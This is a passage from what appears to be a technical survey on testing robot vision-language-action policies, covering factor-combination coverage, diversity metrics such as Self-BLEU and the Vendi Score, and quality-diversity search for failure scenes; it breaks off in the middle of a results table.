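A neural network's actions depend on the whole image at once, with no separate code for a combination such as dim light and a shifted camera, so the findings about ordinary software may not apply. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues measured how much pairs of factors matter for the policy OpenVLA-OFT. They ran 2,000 trials for each of six factors and each of the 15 pairs, excluding the instruction as a factor because the policy tends to ignore it.

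If two changes act independently, each should multiply the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. The policy succeeds in 97.1% of unchanged scenes, in 85.8% with a new background and in 57.3% with a new camera view. The prediction for both together is therefore 0.858 × 0.573 / 0.971, or about 51%. The measured rate was 37.7%. Some of the other pairs came closer to the prediction:

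| Two changes | Success with each alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background, noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Lighting, camera | 82.1%, 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Starting pose, noise | 39.1%, 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Layout, lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs did worse than predicted, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Fei and colleagues found the difference statistically significant for 12 of them. Only five remain significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for running 15 tests, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 did worse than predicted.

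Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". That seems too strong, because the single-factor results predict most of the loss. A developer with only those results would still know that the camera and the starting pose are the main problems, but would consistently overestimate how well the policy handles two changes at once. For example, changing the background seems almost harmless alone but does considerably more damage when the camera has also moved.

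In a deterministic program, a combination that triggers a fault does so every time, so one test is enough. But OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.7% of trials with a new background and camera view, so a single scene with that pair could easily pass. A failure wouldn't show that the two changes interact, because the policy often fails with the new camera view alone. Distinguishing the 37.7% success rate from the predicted 51% takes roughly a hundred rollouts. A covering array with one rollout per scene can therefore show that the suite has tried every pair, but not how well the policy handles each one.

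A study of training data also supports covering pairs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained policies to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. This makes 64 tasks and 48 value pairs. A policy trained on 16 tasks that contained every pair exactly once succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6%, so leaving out most of the triples barely lowered the success rate.

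Another policy trained on four tasks that together contained every object, container and button once. It did well on those four but succeeded in only 0.4% of trials on the other 60. A test suite made of the same four tasks would cover every value of every factor and give a high success rate, but it would not reveal that the policy fails on almost all the other tasks. The cause was apparently not a lack of skill, because further training with one demonstration per task raised success on the 60 tasks to 54.7%. For policies trained on the same number of tasks, success on an unseen task generally rose with how many of its three pairs of values had appeared in training.

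The evidence is indirect because it concerns which combinations a policy needs in training, whereas a tester wants to know which ones make it fail. The task's three parts were also independent of one another, and the researchers trained their policies from scratch instead of starting from a large pretrained VLA. They expect longer tasks to need combinations of more than two factors.

In another of their tasks, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on a later part of the instruction. With the number of training tasks fixed, policies trained on more pairs of first object and second container succeeded more often on new tasks and put both objects into the same container less often. T-way coverage gives every pair equal weight, so a suite could have high pair coverage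 and still miss many of the pairs on which the correct action depends.

### Comparing combinations in tests and training data

If a policy tends to handle new tasks better when it has seen their pairs of factor values before, a tester should know which pairs in the test suite are new to it. With NIST's combination differencing, the tester lists all the t-way combinations in the training data and in the test suite, then subtracts the first set from the second. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker also define a similarity ratio, the number of combinations that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either.

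Suppose the demonstrations for the pick-up task show every object in every zone, but always in normal light, with the default camera and a clear table. They contain 43 value pairs. The 16-scene covering array contains all 101, so 58 of its pairs are new to the policy, and the similarity ratio is 43/101, or 0.43. If the tester used suite A instead, no pair would be new and the ratio would be 1. A high score on suite A would show only that the policy had learned its demonstrations.

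Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe using the same idea to judge whether a model trained on one data set will work on another. The model is expected to be more accurate when the two sets differ less in their combinations. The results of Wang, Wu and colleagues fit this expectation. However, a large difference doesn't show that a policy will fail, and which new pairs matter depends on the task.

Differencing can also help to locate a fault. The tester takes the combinations in the failing scenes and removes those that also appear in passing scenes. If the policy fails only when the light is dim and the camera is shifted, the covering array produces one failing scene, with the apple at the far left, and 15 passing ones. Four of the failing scene's ten pairs also appear in passing scenes, which leaves six suspects:

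- apple and far left
- apple and dim light
- apple and shifted camera
- far left and dim light
- far left and shifted camera
- dim light and shifted camera

The tester can then run a scene with a can at the near left, in dim light, with a shifted camera and a clear table. Dim light with a shifted camera is the only pair of conditions in this scene that has not yet appeared in a passing test. If the scene fails, that pair is the cause, assuming that the failure comes from a pair.

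This works neatly only when the same scene always gives the same result. A policy can pass once with a combination that usually makes it fail. For nondeterministic systems, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker count how often each combination occurs in the two groups and keep those that are more common in one group by a chosen multiple. They warn that with many possible combinations and few observations, some will look suspicious by chance. That is a serious problem with 314 triples and a few dozen rollouts.

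### Combinations of latent variables

The methods so far need a list of factors, which doesn't exist for a collection of photographs or generated images. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Input Distribution Coverage* gets around this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Training pushes the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

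The tester divides the range of each latent variable into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, for instance, the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The encoder converts every test image into its latent variables, and the tester counts how many of the possible t-way combinations of intervals occur. One set-up for handwritten digits has nine latent variables with 20 intervals each, which gives C(9, 3) × 20³ = 672,000 possible 3-way combinations.

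With many normally distributed variables, nearly all the probability lies in a shell at a certain distance from the centre. The method therefore removes factor combinations that can't occur inside the chosen shell from the denominator of the coverage measure.

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to create tests. Its tool, CIT4DNN, builds a covering array of intervals, picks a point for each row, and decodes it into an image. A tester can also generate rare images by choosing a shell further from the centre. CIT4DNN achieved 9 times the coverage of SINVAD, an earlier tool that also uses a generative model, and found 6.5 times as many faults. Because CIT4DNN builds its tests to maximise coverage, the number of faults is better evidence that the method helps.

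The main weakness is that a latent variable may not correspond to anything physical. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes a way to assess test sets for neural networks, points out that the method relies on "disentangled" variables, each of which captures one feature of the images. The tester must also choose the number of variables. For a robot scene, one variable might mix brightness with table colour, while the camera angle is spread across four others. Full pair coverage of the latent variables would then not guarantee that any image combines dim light with a shifted camera. An engineer who learns that interval 4 of variable 3 never occurs with interval 17 of variable 8 has no obvious way to build the missing scene.

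With CIT4DNN, a tester can reuse the same covering array for any data set whose model has the same number of latent variables, and can shuffle the array's columns to get another valid array. This saves a lot of computing time, but it's possible only because the array contains no information about what the variables represent.

The method also measures coverage only of images like those in the autoencoder's training data. If all of those images show normal lighting, a suite could reach 100% coverage without a dim scene. Generating tests this way is also harder for robots, because a policy needs new images as the arm moves and a decoded image is a still picture. A tester could use the latent variables to measure coverage from the first camera image of each simulated scene, but would still need a simulator to create the scenes and run the policy.

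## Diversity of task descriptions and scene images

A tester who can compare two members of a suite can measure its diversity without a reference set. Text is the easiest thing to compare in a generated suite, because a language model often writes a description of each task before any scene exists. Researchers therefore often measure how diverse the descriptions are, and some do the same for images of the initial scenes.

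### Shared wording and embedding distance

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how much of a text's wording also appears in reference texts. Let p₁ be the share of the text's words that occur in a reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for texts that are shorter than their references. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU of all the descriptions in a suite, with each one scored against all the others. It runs from 0, when the descriptions share no wording, to 1, when they are identical. Papers often report 1 − Self-BLEU, so that a higher value means more diversity.

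Two pairs of instructions for the pick-up task illustrate this measure. To keep the numbers simple, the calculation uses only single words and two-word sequences. "Pick up the can" and "pick up the sponge" share three of their four words and two of their three two-word sequences. Self-BLEU is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71, so the diversity is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. "Pick up the can" and "grab that soda tin" share no words, so their diversity is 1. A tester who wants different tasks would rank the first pair as more diverse, because only that pair describes two different tasks.

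Embeddings are supposed to solve this problem, because the encoder (the network that produces them) should give paraphrases similar lists of numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise cosine distance of a suite is then

mean distance = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of different members)

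If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity over all pairs (including each member with itself) equals the squared length of the average embedding. For a given suite size, the mean distance therefore depends only on that length, so a suite made up of a few tight clusters can have the same mean distance as one that is evenly spread out.

### Suites with the same mean distance

Two suites of eight scenes can have the same mean pairwise distance even if one contains only two different scenes and the other contains eight. Suite C consists of two groups of four identical scenes, and scenes from different groups have a similarity of 0. Of its 28 pairs, 16 have a distance of 1 and 12 have a distance of 0, so its mean distance is 16/28 = 4/7. In suite D, every pair of scenes has a similarity of 3/7, so the mean distance is also 4/7.

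The Vendi Score can tell them apart. The tester puts the similarities of all n members into a table K with n rows and n columns, and with 1s on the diagonal, then computes the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. For a similarity such as the cosine, these are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

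It is 1 when all members are identical and n when no two have anything in common, so it can be read as an effective number of distinct members.

Geometric diversity uses the determinant of a similar table, whose entries are the dot products of the embeddings:

geometric diversity = det(E Eᵀ)

Each row of E is the embedding of one member. The determinant of E Eᵀ is the squared volume of the box that has the embeddings as its edges. It is zero when one edge lies in the space spanned by the others. If the embeddings have length 1, E Eᵀ equals K.

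| | Suite C | Suite D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Eigenvalues of K/8 | 1/2 (twice), 0 (six times) | 1/2 (once), 1/14 (seven times) |
| Vendi Score | 2 | √28, about 5.3 |
| Geometric diversity | 0 | 0.08 |

The mean distance is even less informative in large suites. If such a suite consists of k equally sized groups, where the scenes within a group are identical and the groups have nothing in common, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from ten groups to a hundred raises the mean distance from 0.90 to 0.99, which most readers would take for a small improvement, while the Vendi Score rises from 10 to 100.

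Geometric diversity is a poor measure for large suites. A single duplicate makes the score zero, however varied the other scenes are. The score is also zero when a suite has more scenes than the embedding has numbers, so with a 384-number embedding, any suite of 385 or more scenes scores zero. The measure is better suited to comparing small batches of equal size, and software-testing researchers have studied whether image batches with higher geometric diversity expose more faults in neural networks.

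The Vendi Score has a milder version of the same limit. With cosine similarity, it can't exceed the number of entries in the embedding, so 10,000 scenes with 384-entry embeddings could score at most 384. The score also doesn't count distinct situations. Suppose the similarity of two scenes in the pick-up task is the share of the five factors on which they match. Suite A, which pairs every object with every zone under fixed conditions, then scores 3.2. The complete set of 288 scenes scores only 9.2 because most pairs of scenes match on at least one factor, but this doesn't mean that nine scenes would be an adequate test.

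Mean distance, used as a diversity score, can fall as coverage rises. Suite B, which spreads its 16 scenes evenly over lighting, camera and clutter, has a coverage of 5.6% and a mean distance of 0.71. Adding the other 272 scenes would raise the coverage to 100% but lower the mean distance to 0.67.

### The scores that task generators report

RoboGen, a system from 2023 in which GPT-4 proposed robot tasks and helped to build scenes for them, is an early example of both text and image scores. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *RoboGen*, compared 106 of its tasks with four benchmarks designed by people and with GenSim, another generator. They scored the task descriptions with Self-BLEU and Sentence-BERT, a text encoder, and the pictures of the starting scenes with two image encoders, ViT and CLIP. All the figures are similarities, so lower values mean more diversity:

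| Task set | Tasks | Self-BLEU | Text embedding | Image, ViT | Image, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 106 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.762 |
| Behavior-100 | 100 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 | 0.833 |
| RLBench | 106 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.864 |
| MetaWorld | 50 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 | 0.867 |
| ManiSkill2 | 20 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 | 0.828 |
| GenSim | 70 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 | 0.932 |

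RoboGen was the most diverse on all four measures. ManiSkill2 was by far the worst on Self-BLEU but second on the other three, so its 20 descriptions probably reuse the same phrases for quite different tasks. The sets also differ in size, which affects Self-BLEU because a description in a larger set has more chances to match another one.

The same RoboGen images have an average similarity of 0.193 when measured with ViT and 0.762 with CLIP, so neither figure means much alone. The ranking of the six sets is more trustworthy than the individual values because it is nearly the same with both encoders, with only Behavior-100 and RLBench switching places.

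Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. RLBench's text similarity of 0.200 corresponds to a diversity of 0.80, but *ReGen*, which also uses Sentence-BERT, reports a diversity of 0.58 for RLBench, slightly above the 0.579 for RoboGen's manipulation tasks. The two papers may have used different Sentence-BERT encoders or different texts to represent each task.

ReGen starts with a robot behaviour and uses a language model to propose reasons for it. For "open the door", the reasons include letting a pet in and picking up a delivery, and the system adds the matching objects to the scene. From ten of RoboGen's tasks it produced 38 environments, and the text diversity rose from 0.554 to 0.656. That score is well above that of RLBench, which has 106 environments, each with its own reward function (the rule that scores the robot during training). ReGen's 38 environments still use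 only the original ten reward functions. The simulator leaves out the pet's movements, so the robot opens the same kind of door with a dog standing outside. The text score therefore rose without adding a new skill for the robot to learn, although the extra objects might still confuse a policy.

Another ReGen experiment shows how easily random wording affects Self-BLEU. The researchers used a plain prompt to generate driving scenarios with a language model, varying two settings that control how random the wording is. With both settings at 0, the Self-BLEU diversity was 0.41. With both at 1, it was 0.78, while the embedding diversity only rose from 0.149 to 0.177. ReGen's own Self-BLEU diversity was 0.74, so the plain prompt with both settings at 1 did at least as well, although the paper concludes that ReGen beat all the baselines on both measures. ReGen's higher embedding diversity, 0.227,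 is better evidence for the method.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGene*, provide a check on text scores because they also measured coverage. RoboGene, a different system from RoboGen, generates tasks for collecting training data on real robots. It keeps a count of how often it has used each item in a library of 1,137 objects and 118 skills, and favours those it has used least. Zhang and colleagues compared 900 of its tasks with 900 each from fixed rules, human experts and two language models:

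| Source of the tasks | BLEU-4 (0–100) | Text cosine similarity (0–100) | Objects covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 56.5 | 69.8 | 21% | 48% |
| Human experts | 55.6 | 68.9 | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 34.6 | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 34.6 | 22% | 25% |
| RoboGene | 1.8 | 29.1 | 63% | 92% |

RoboGene did best on every measure, so the text scores picked out the right winner. They did badly on the rest. The rule-based tasks had the most repetitive descriptions but covered about twice as many skills as those from GPT-4o. The human experts' descriptions were almost as repetitive, yet their tasks covered more objects than those of either language model. Templates make descriptions look alike even when the content changes, and a fluent language model can describe the same few skills in many ways. (High coverage wasn't a sign of good tasks either. The rules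 produced requests such as cooking a wrench, and on average human operators controlling the robots completed the rule-based tasks in only 48% of attempts.)

The text scores also poorly predicted which tasks were useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on tasks from four of the five sources, fine-tuned them on five new tasks, and ran each policy 1,500 times on real robots with changed objects, backgrounds, lighting or instructions. The policy trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded in 40.2% of trials, compared with 19.0% for the experts' repetitively worded tasks, 17.8% for Gemini's and 15.8% for GPT-4o's. Halving the text similarity didn't improve success rates in these comparisons, although a task's value for training isn't the same as its value for testing.

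### Text diversity and prediction error

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*. They evaluated GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA, three pipelines that use large pretrained models to generate tasks and then record a robot attempting them. They argued that a diverse set of tasks should give a robot a wide range of physical experience, which might not be apparent from the task descriptions. So they measured the diversity of the descriptions and of the recorded movements separately.

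For the descriptions, they computed the average similarity of each task to all the others, took the logarithm, averaged over the tasks and reversed the sign:

text diversity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln(average similarity of task i to the other N − 1 tasks)

A set of identical descriptions scores 0, and a score of 0.75 corresponds to a typical similarity of about 0.47. This formula has the same weakness as the mean distance. Each scene's average similarity to the others is 3/7 in both suite C and suite D, so both suites would score 0.85.

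Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation with four encoders. MiniLM and MPNet are small models designed for comparing sentences, and the other two are large Llama models.

| All tasks from | MiniLM | MPNet | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

GenSim is the least diverse of the three according to MiniLM and the most diverse according to Llama-3.2-90B. BBSEA ranks first with three of the four encoders, but its lead with Llama-3.1-70B is only 0.03. Chen and colleagues concluded that text evaluation "does not consistently and reliably capture the diversity of generated tasks".

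To measure how varied the movements were, they used a world model based on the design of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system. A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next from its current observation and action. They divided the tasks into eight groups by skill, objects or setting, and recorded the robot's attempts. For each group, they trained the model on 10, 20 or 40 recorded episodes and measured its prediction error on all 40. If the episodes are alike, training on 10 should be enough to predict the rest, and the error will be low from the start. If they are varied, the error should start high and fall as training episodes are added.

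| Task group | Text, MiniLM | Text, Llama-3.2-90B | Error, 10 episodes | Error, 40 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim: stacking | 0.49 | 0.33 | 115.0 | 24.5 |
| GenSim: placement | 0.55 | 0.15 | 245.0 | 29.5 |
| GenSim: piles | 0.42 | 0.40 | 68.3 | 14.5 |
| GenSim: assembling | 0.53 | 0.29 | 105.4 | 29.6 |
| RoboGen: table-top | 0.88 | 0.26 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| RoboGen: ground | 0.78 | 0.24 | 45.8 | 14.5 |
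| BBSEA: table-top | 1.22 | 0.26 | 561.6 | 87.9 |
| BBSEA: drawer | 0.37 | 0.28 | 402.4 | 69.6 |

Of the four GenSim groups, the placement tasks had the highest error and the piles tasks had the lowest. This makes sense because the placement tasks involve different kinds of objects and different ways of placing them, while the piles tasks all involve pushing small objects across a table to a target. MiniLM also ranks placement first and piles last, but Llama-3.2-90B ranks them in the opposite order.

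RoboGen is the clearest example of how diverse task descriptions can accompany similar movements. Its two groups had the second and third most diverse descriptions according to MiniLM, but the two lowest prediction errors. Chen and colleagues traced the low errors mainly to how RoboGen records data. Every attempt at a task starts from the same initial state, which a tester could not learn from the descriptions alone, so the movements within each task are similar and easy to learn.

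Across all eight groups, the text scores are practically unrelated to the prediction error after ten episodes, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.17 for the four encoders. This is not strong evidence against the text scores, because prediction error is not an established measure of diversity. The pipelines use different actions and recording lengths, and the BBSEA data include failed attempts, so the errors may partly reflect how difficult each pipeline's recordings are to predict. BBSEA's drawer tasks have almost identical descriptions, such as "open the drawer using handle", yet their error is the second highest. Either the movements varied much more than the descriptions, or the recordings were hard to predict for some other reason.

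Comparisons within one pipeline are fairer. Among the four GenSim groups, the rank correlation between text diversity and prediction error is 0.8 for MiniLM and MPNet and −0.8 for both Llama models. Four groups are too few to show that the small encoders are better, but the sign of the correlation changes with the choice of encoder.

The paper's abstract reports that its results are highly consistent with human evaluations, but those evaluations don't support the diversity scores because they didn't ask how diverse the tasks were. The 18 robotics researchers who took part judged whether scenes looked realistic and whether the robot had completed its task.

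Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on each group and tested it with new colours, arrangements and starting positions. GenSim's policies earned average rewards of 0.08 to 0.32, where 1 means success. Those from RoboGen and BBSEA never succeeded, even though BBSEA led on both text diversity (by three of the four encoders) and prediction error. As with RoboGene, this result concerns the value of tasks for training, but it is another reason not to treat a high diversity score as a sign of quality.

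### Paraphrases, wallpaper and a two-centimetre shift

Three small changes to the pick-up task show which differences each measure fails to detect. The first rewords the instruction, the second changes the wallpaper behind the table, and the third moves the can two centimetres closer to a box. After the third change, the gripper's finger no longer fits between the can and the box, so the robot has to grasp the can from above.

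| Change | Wording (1 − Self-BLEU) | Text embeddings | Image embeddings | Movement the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | large change | small change | no change | same |
| New wallpaper | no change | no change | often a large change | same |
| Can moved by 2 cm | no change | no change | small change | different grasp |

Two of these cases leave the movement unchanged, but they can still be useful tests. The effect of a paraphrase depends on the policy, since some VLAs largely ignore the instruction while other policies are very sensitive to its wording.

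In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched for such paraphrases. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short name for the task, and asked it for a list of instructions. They sampled five lists, kept the one with the most diverse CLIP embeddings, and ran the policy on it. Instructions on which the policy failed were added to the next prompt as examples. The resulting instructions had clearly less wording in common with one another than the benchmarks' own instructions or simple rephrasings of them did, but their CLIP and BERT embeddings were about as diverse. Karnik and colleagues had expected this, because instructions for the same task mean roughly the same thing.

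The policies' success rates still dropped sharply. 3D-Diffuser succeeded about 90% of the time with the CALVIN benchmark's original instructions, 67% with rephrased ones and 53% with those from the new method. OpenVLA's success at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31%. In this case the embeddings did not capture the variation that caused failures, but the cruder word-matching score did.

That doesn't make BLEU a good predictor of failures in general. The new instructions also contained rare wording, such as "suppress its glow" for turning off a light, and extra steps not in the originals. Later rounds were also more likely to produce failures because their prompts contained earlier failures. Some of the variety came from instructions that no longer matched the task. One instruction for pushing an object into a drawer was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", and a policy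 that obeys it will open the drawer and fail the test.

Measuring image diversity has a similar problem with backgrounds. In the simulator behind *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a generated background changes the camera images but not the physics, so researchers can re-render one recorded trajectory with new backgrounds. This is useful for producing training images, but it could also raise the average distance between image embeddings, the measure that Zhao and colleagues use, without adding any new movement.

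Different layouts don't necessarily test different abilities either. Moving a shelf, a lamp and three boxes visibly changes a room, but if none of them is near the arm's path, the robot can pick up the can exactly as before. *HolidayFactory 1.0* lists the diversity of generated scenes as an open question. Its benchmark groups runs by scene variant and by the kinds of variation the tester declared, which at least shows what is supposed to differ.

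The two-centimetre shift is the most worrying case, because all the scores stay almost the same while the correct action changes. In a picture 224 pixels wide that shows a table one metre across, the can moves by about four pixels, and the description is still "pick up the can". Yet slight shifts of the objects made OpenVLA and π0 fail on one perturbed version of LIBERO.

In simulation, a tester can compute similarities from the known positions of the objects instead of using the encoder. For example, the similarity of two scenes can be exp(−d/s), where d is the distance between the can's positions and s is a scale the tester chooses. With s = 2 cm, two scenes whose cans are 2 cm apart have a similarity of 0.37 and a combined Vendi Score of 1.87. With s = 20 cm, the similarity is 0.90 and the score is 1.21. The scale plays the same role as the width of a cell does for coverage, so the tester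 still has to know how large a shift is likely to matter. Even then, the score gives a shift towards the box the same weight as a shift into open space.

### Broken scenes and unsuitable encoders

Faulty scenes can also raise a diversity score. In *OccSim*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the Vendi Score to evaluate a generator of driving environments and warned that structural breakdown inflates diversity scores. They tested an older generator, UniScene, with and without the detailed road maps it normally relies on. They also measured FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real data. With the maps, UniScene had an FID of 33.1 and a Vendi Score of 1.55. Without them, its FID rose to 215.6 and its Vendi Score to 3.82, the highest in the comparison. OccSim's own scenes had a Vendi Score of at most 2.35, with an FID of about 50 or less.

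Liu and colleagues report diversity together with realism and the connectedness of the roads. They also collected collapsed scenes with no coherent content as a reference for unusable output. For a robot test suite, the equivalent precaution is to remove scenes with overlapping objects or impossible tasks before computing diversity, because otherwise a generator could improve its score by making more mistakes.

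Changing the encoder is harder to guard against because there is no correct encoder to compare with. A tester can at least try an encoder first on two small sets, one of them obviously more diverse than the other. BBSEA's tasks would work well for this, because the drawer descriptions are nearly all alike and the table-top ones are not. With MiniLM, the table-top group scores 1.22 and the drawer group 0.37. With both Llama models, the drawer group scores slightly higher than the table-top group, which would be a good reason not to use them to score the rest of the suite.

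## Diversity in the policy's behaviour and internal states

Image and text encoders have no information about the gripper, so they cannot be used to determine whether a two-centimetre shift of the can matters. Testers can instead compare scenes by their effect on the policy. They can record what the arm does, such as the direction from which it grasps the can, or read the policy's activations, which are the numbers its neural network computes internally from a camera image. Under a measure based on movement, new wallpaper adds no diversity if the arm's path stays the same.

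The drawback of such a score is that it applies to only one policy, so retraining the policy can change the score of a suite that nobody has edited. Measuring movement takes at least one rollout per scene, so scoring 10,000 scenes takes at least 10,000 rollouts. Measuring activations can take less compute, since the first image may be enough, but the tester needs access to the network's internals, as with neuron coverage, which counts the units that a suite activates.

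### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for scenes that are both varied and hard. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed for problems such as finding the fastest robot of every height and weight. In testing, the "best" scene is the one that makes the policy fail most. The algorithm works as follows:

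1. The tester chooses a few features of a rollout and divides their ranges into cells. This grid is the archive.
2. The algorithm generates some random scenes, runs the policy in each, and puts each scene in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, makes a small random change to the scene stored there, and runs the policy in the new scene.
4. If the new scene belongs in an empty cell, the algorithm stores it. If the cell is full, the algorithm keeps whichever scene makes the policy fail more.
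5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

For the pick-up task, the features could be the side from which the gripper approaches and the time it takes to touch the object. After a short search, the archive might contain these failure rates:

| | Quick | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the side | 0.25 | 0.75 | empty |
| From above | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Archive coverage is the share of cells that contain a scene, here 5 of 6, or 83%. The QD Score also takes the failures into account:

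QD Score = sum over filled cells of the highest failure rate in each cell

The score for this archive is 2.5. If the search finds a quick approach from the side that fails 75% of the time, the score rises to 3. A thousand more scenes like the one in the medium cell beside it would add nothing, so a generator can't raise the score by producing similar scenes.

Unlike with the grids of object, zone and lighting, a tester can't directly build a scene for a chosen cell in this archive. Nobody knows in advance which scene, if any, will make the arm approach slowly from the side. Mouret and Clune therefore define coverage over the cells that can be filled, but testers seldom know how many there are.

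### Scenarios with a human operator

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) uses MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot helps by guessing which bottle the person wants and moving towards it. Each scene consists of the bottles' positions and five sideways disturbances to a simulated person's path. In one experiment, the archive divided the distance between two bottles into 25 intervals and how far the person strayed from a straight line into 100. The quality of a scene was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds.

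They compared MAP-Elites with random scenes and with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws scenes from a bell curve and keeps shifting the curve towards the slowest ones. Each method generated 10,000 scenes per run. Dividing the QD Score by the number of filled cells gives the average time in the last column:

| Search | Archive coverage | QD Score | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
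| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

MAP-Elites had the best QD Score because it filled more cells, although the robot took longer on average in the scenes that CMA-ES kept. With this definition of quality, a cell in which the robot succeeds after four seconds still adds four points, so the score can rise without any new failures.

Random search did worse than MAP-Elites because scenes that are spread evenly over their parameters can still cluster in their features. A person stays close to the straight line only if all five disturbances are small. Of 10,000 uniformly random scenes, about 27 would have a deviation in the lowest fifth of the range, which contains 500 cells. MAP-Elites can reach those cells in small steps from neighbouring ones.

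The search also found a surprising failure: when one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the front one, even if the person steered almost perfectly towards the back one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the cost function the robot uses to guess the person's goal, and removing one term fixed the problem. The search could easily have missed this failure, because the archive had no axis for the alignment of the bottles and kept the scene only because it was the slowest in its cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest looking at the first failures, adding axes that describe them, and searching again.

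### Q-DEG

It is harder to say in advance which features matter for a VLA. Q-DEG, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, takes the axes of its archive from the policy's activations. The 25 numbers that define a scene include object positions, camera pose, table colour, light position and reflection colour. If a change contradicts the instruction, for example by moving "the bowl next to the plate" away from the plate, the software makes the smallest correction that restores the instruction's meaning.

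A scene's score is the share of its four rollouts that fail, or 0 if all four fail. To place the scene in the archive, Q-DEG reads the policy's last layer before the action output at the start of each rollout and averages the values over the four rollouts. The average is a list of 1,024 numbers for π0.5, 2,048 for π0-FAST and 4,096 for OpenVLA-OFT. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces this list to two numbers that capture about half of the variance. Q-DEG divides the range of each number into 100 intervals, so the archive has 10,000 cells.

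CMA-ES proposes the scenes, but its reward depends on the cell. With only four rollouts, many scenes tie with the best one already in their cell, which would give the algorithm little to go on. Each cell therefore has a threshold t that starts at 0, and the reward is the scene's score minus t. After each scene, the threshold changes to

new t = 0.9 × t + 0.1 × (the larger of t and the scene's score)

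The first scene with a 75% failure rate in a cell earns 0.75 and raises the cell's t to 0.075. After ten such scenes, t is about 0.49 and the next one earns only 0.26. A scene with a 50% failure rate earns 0.5 in an unvisited cell, so the search shifts towards that cell.

Each of the three VLAs had a budget of 3,200 rollouts, enough to test 800 scenes, which can fill at most 8% of a 10,000-cell archive. Zhao and colleagues compared search methods by how many scenes they found in which the VLA fails only sometimes, and by the average DINOv2 distance between those scenes. The two main alternatives were random scenes close to the default ones and CMA-ES optimizing only for failure.

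All three methods found hundreds of such scenes. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG found the most on π0.5, the most robust of the three policies. Q-DEG's scenes also had the highest average DINOv2 image distance for every policy. The search never used DINOv2, so this is a useful check, but image distance doesn't measure whether the arm moved differently.

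Most of the uniform sampler's scenes were too hard to be informative. Among the usable scenes, the average image distance was 0.291 for π0.5 and 0.255 for OpenVLA-OFT. It was 0 for π0-FAST because no scene was usable. The same sampler's diversity score therefore depends on which scenes the policy sometimes passes.

### Retraining on the scenes found

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each VLA on its own successful rollouts in the hard scenes, after setting aside a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG's scenes:

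| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
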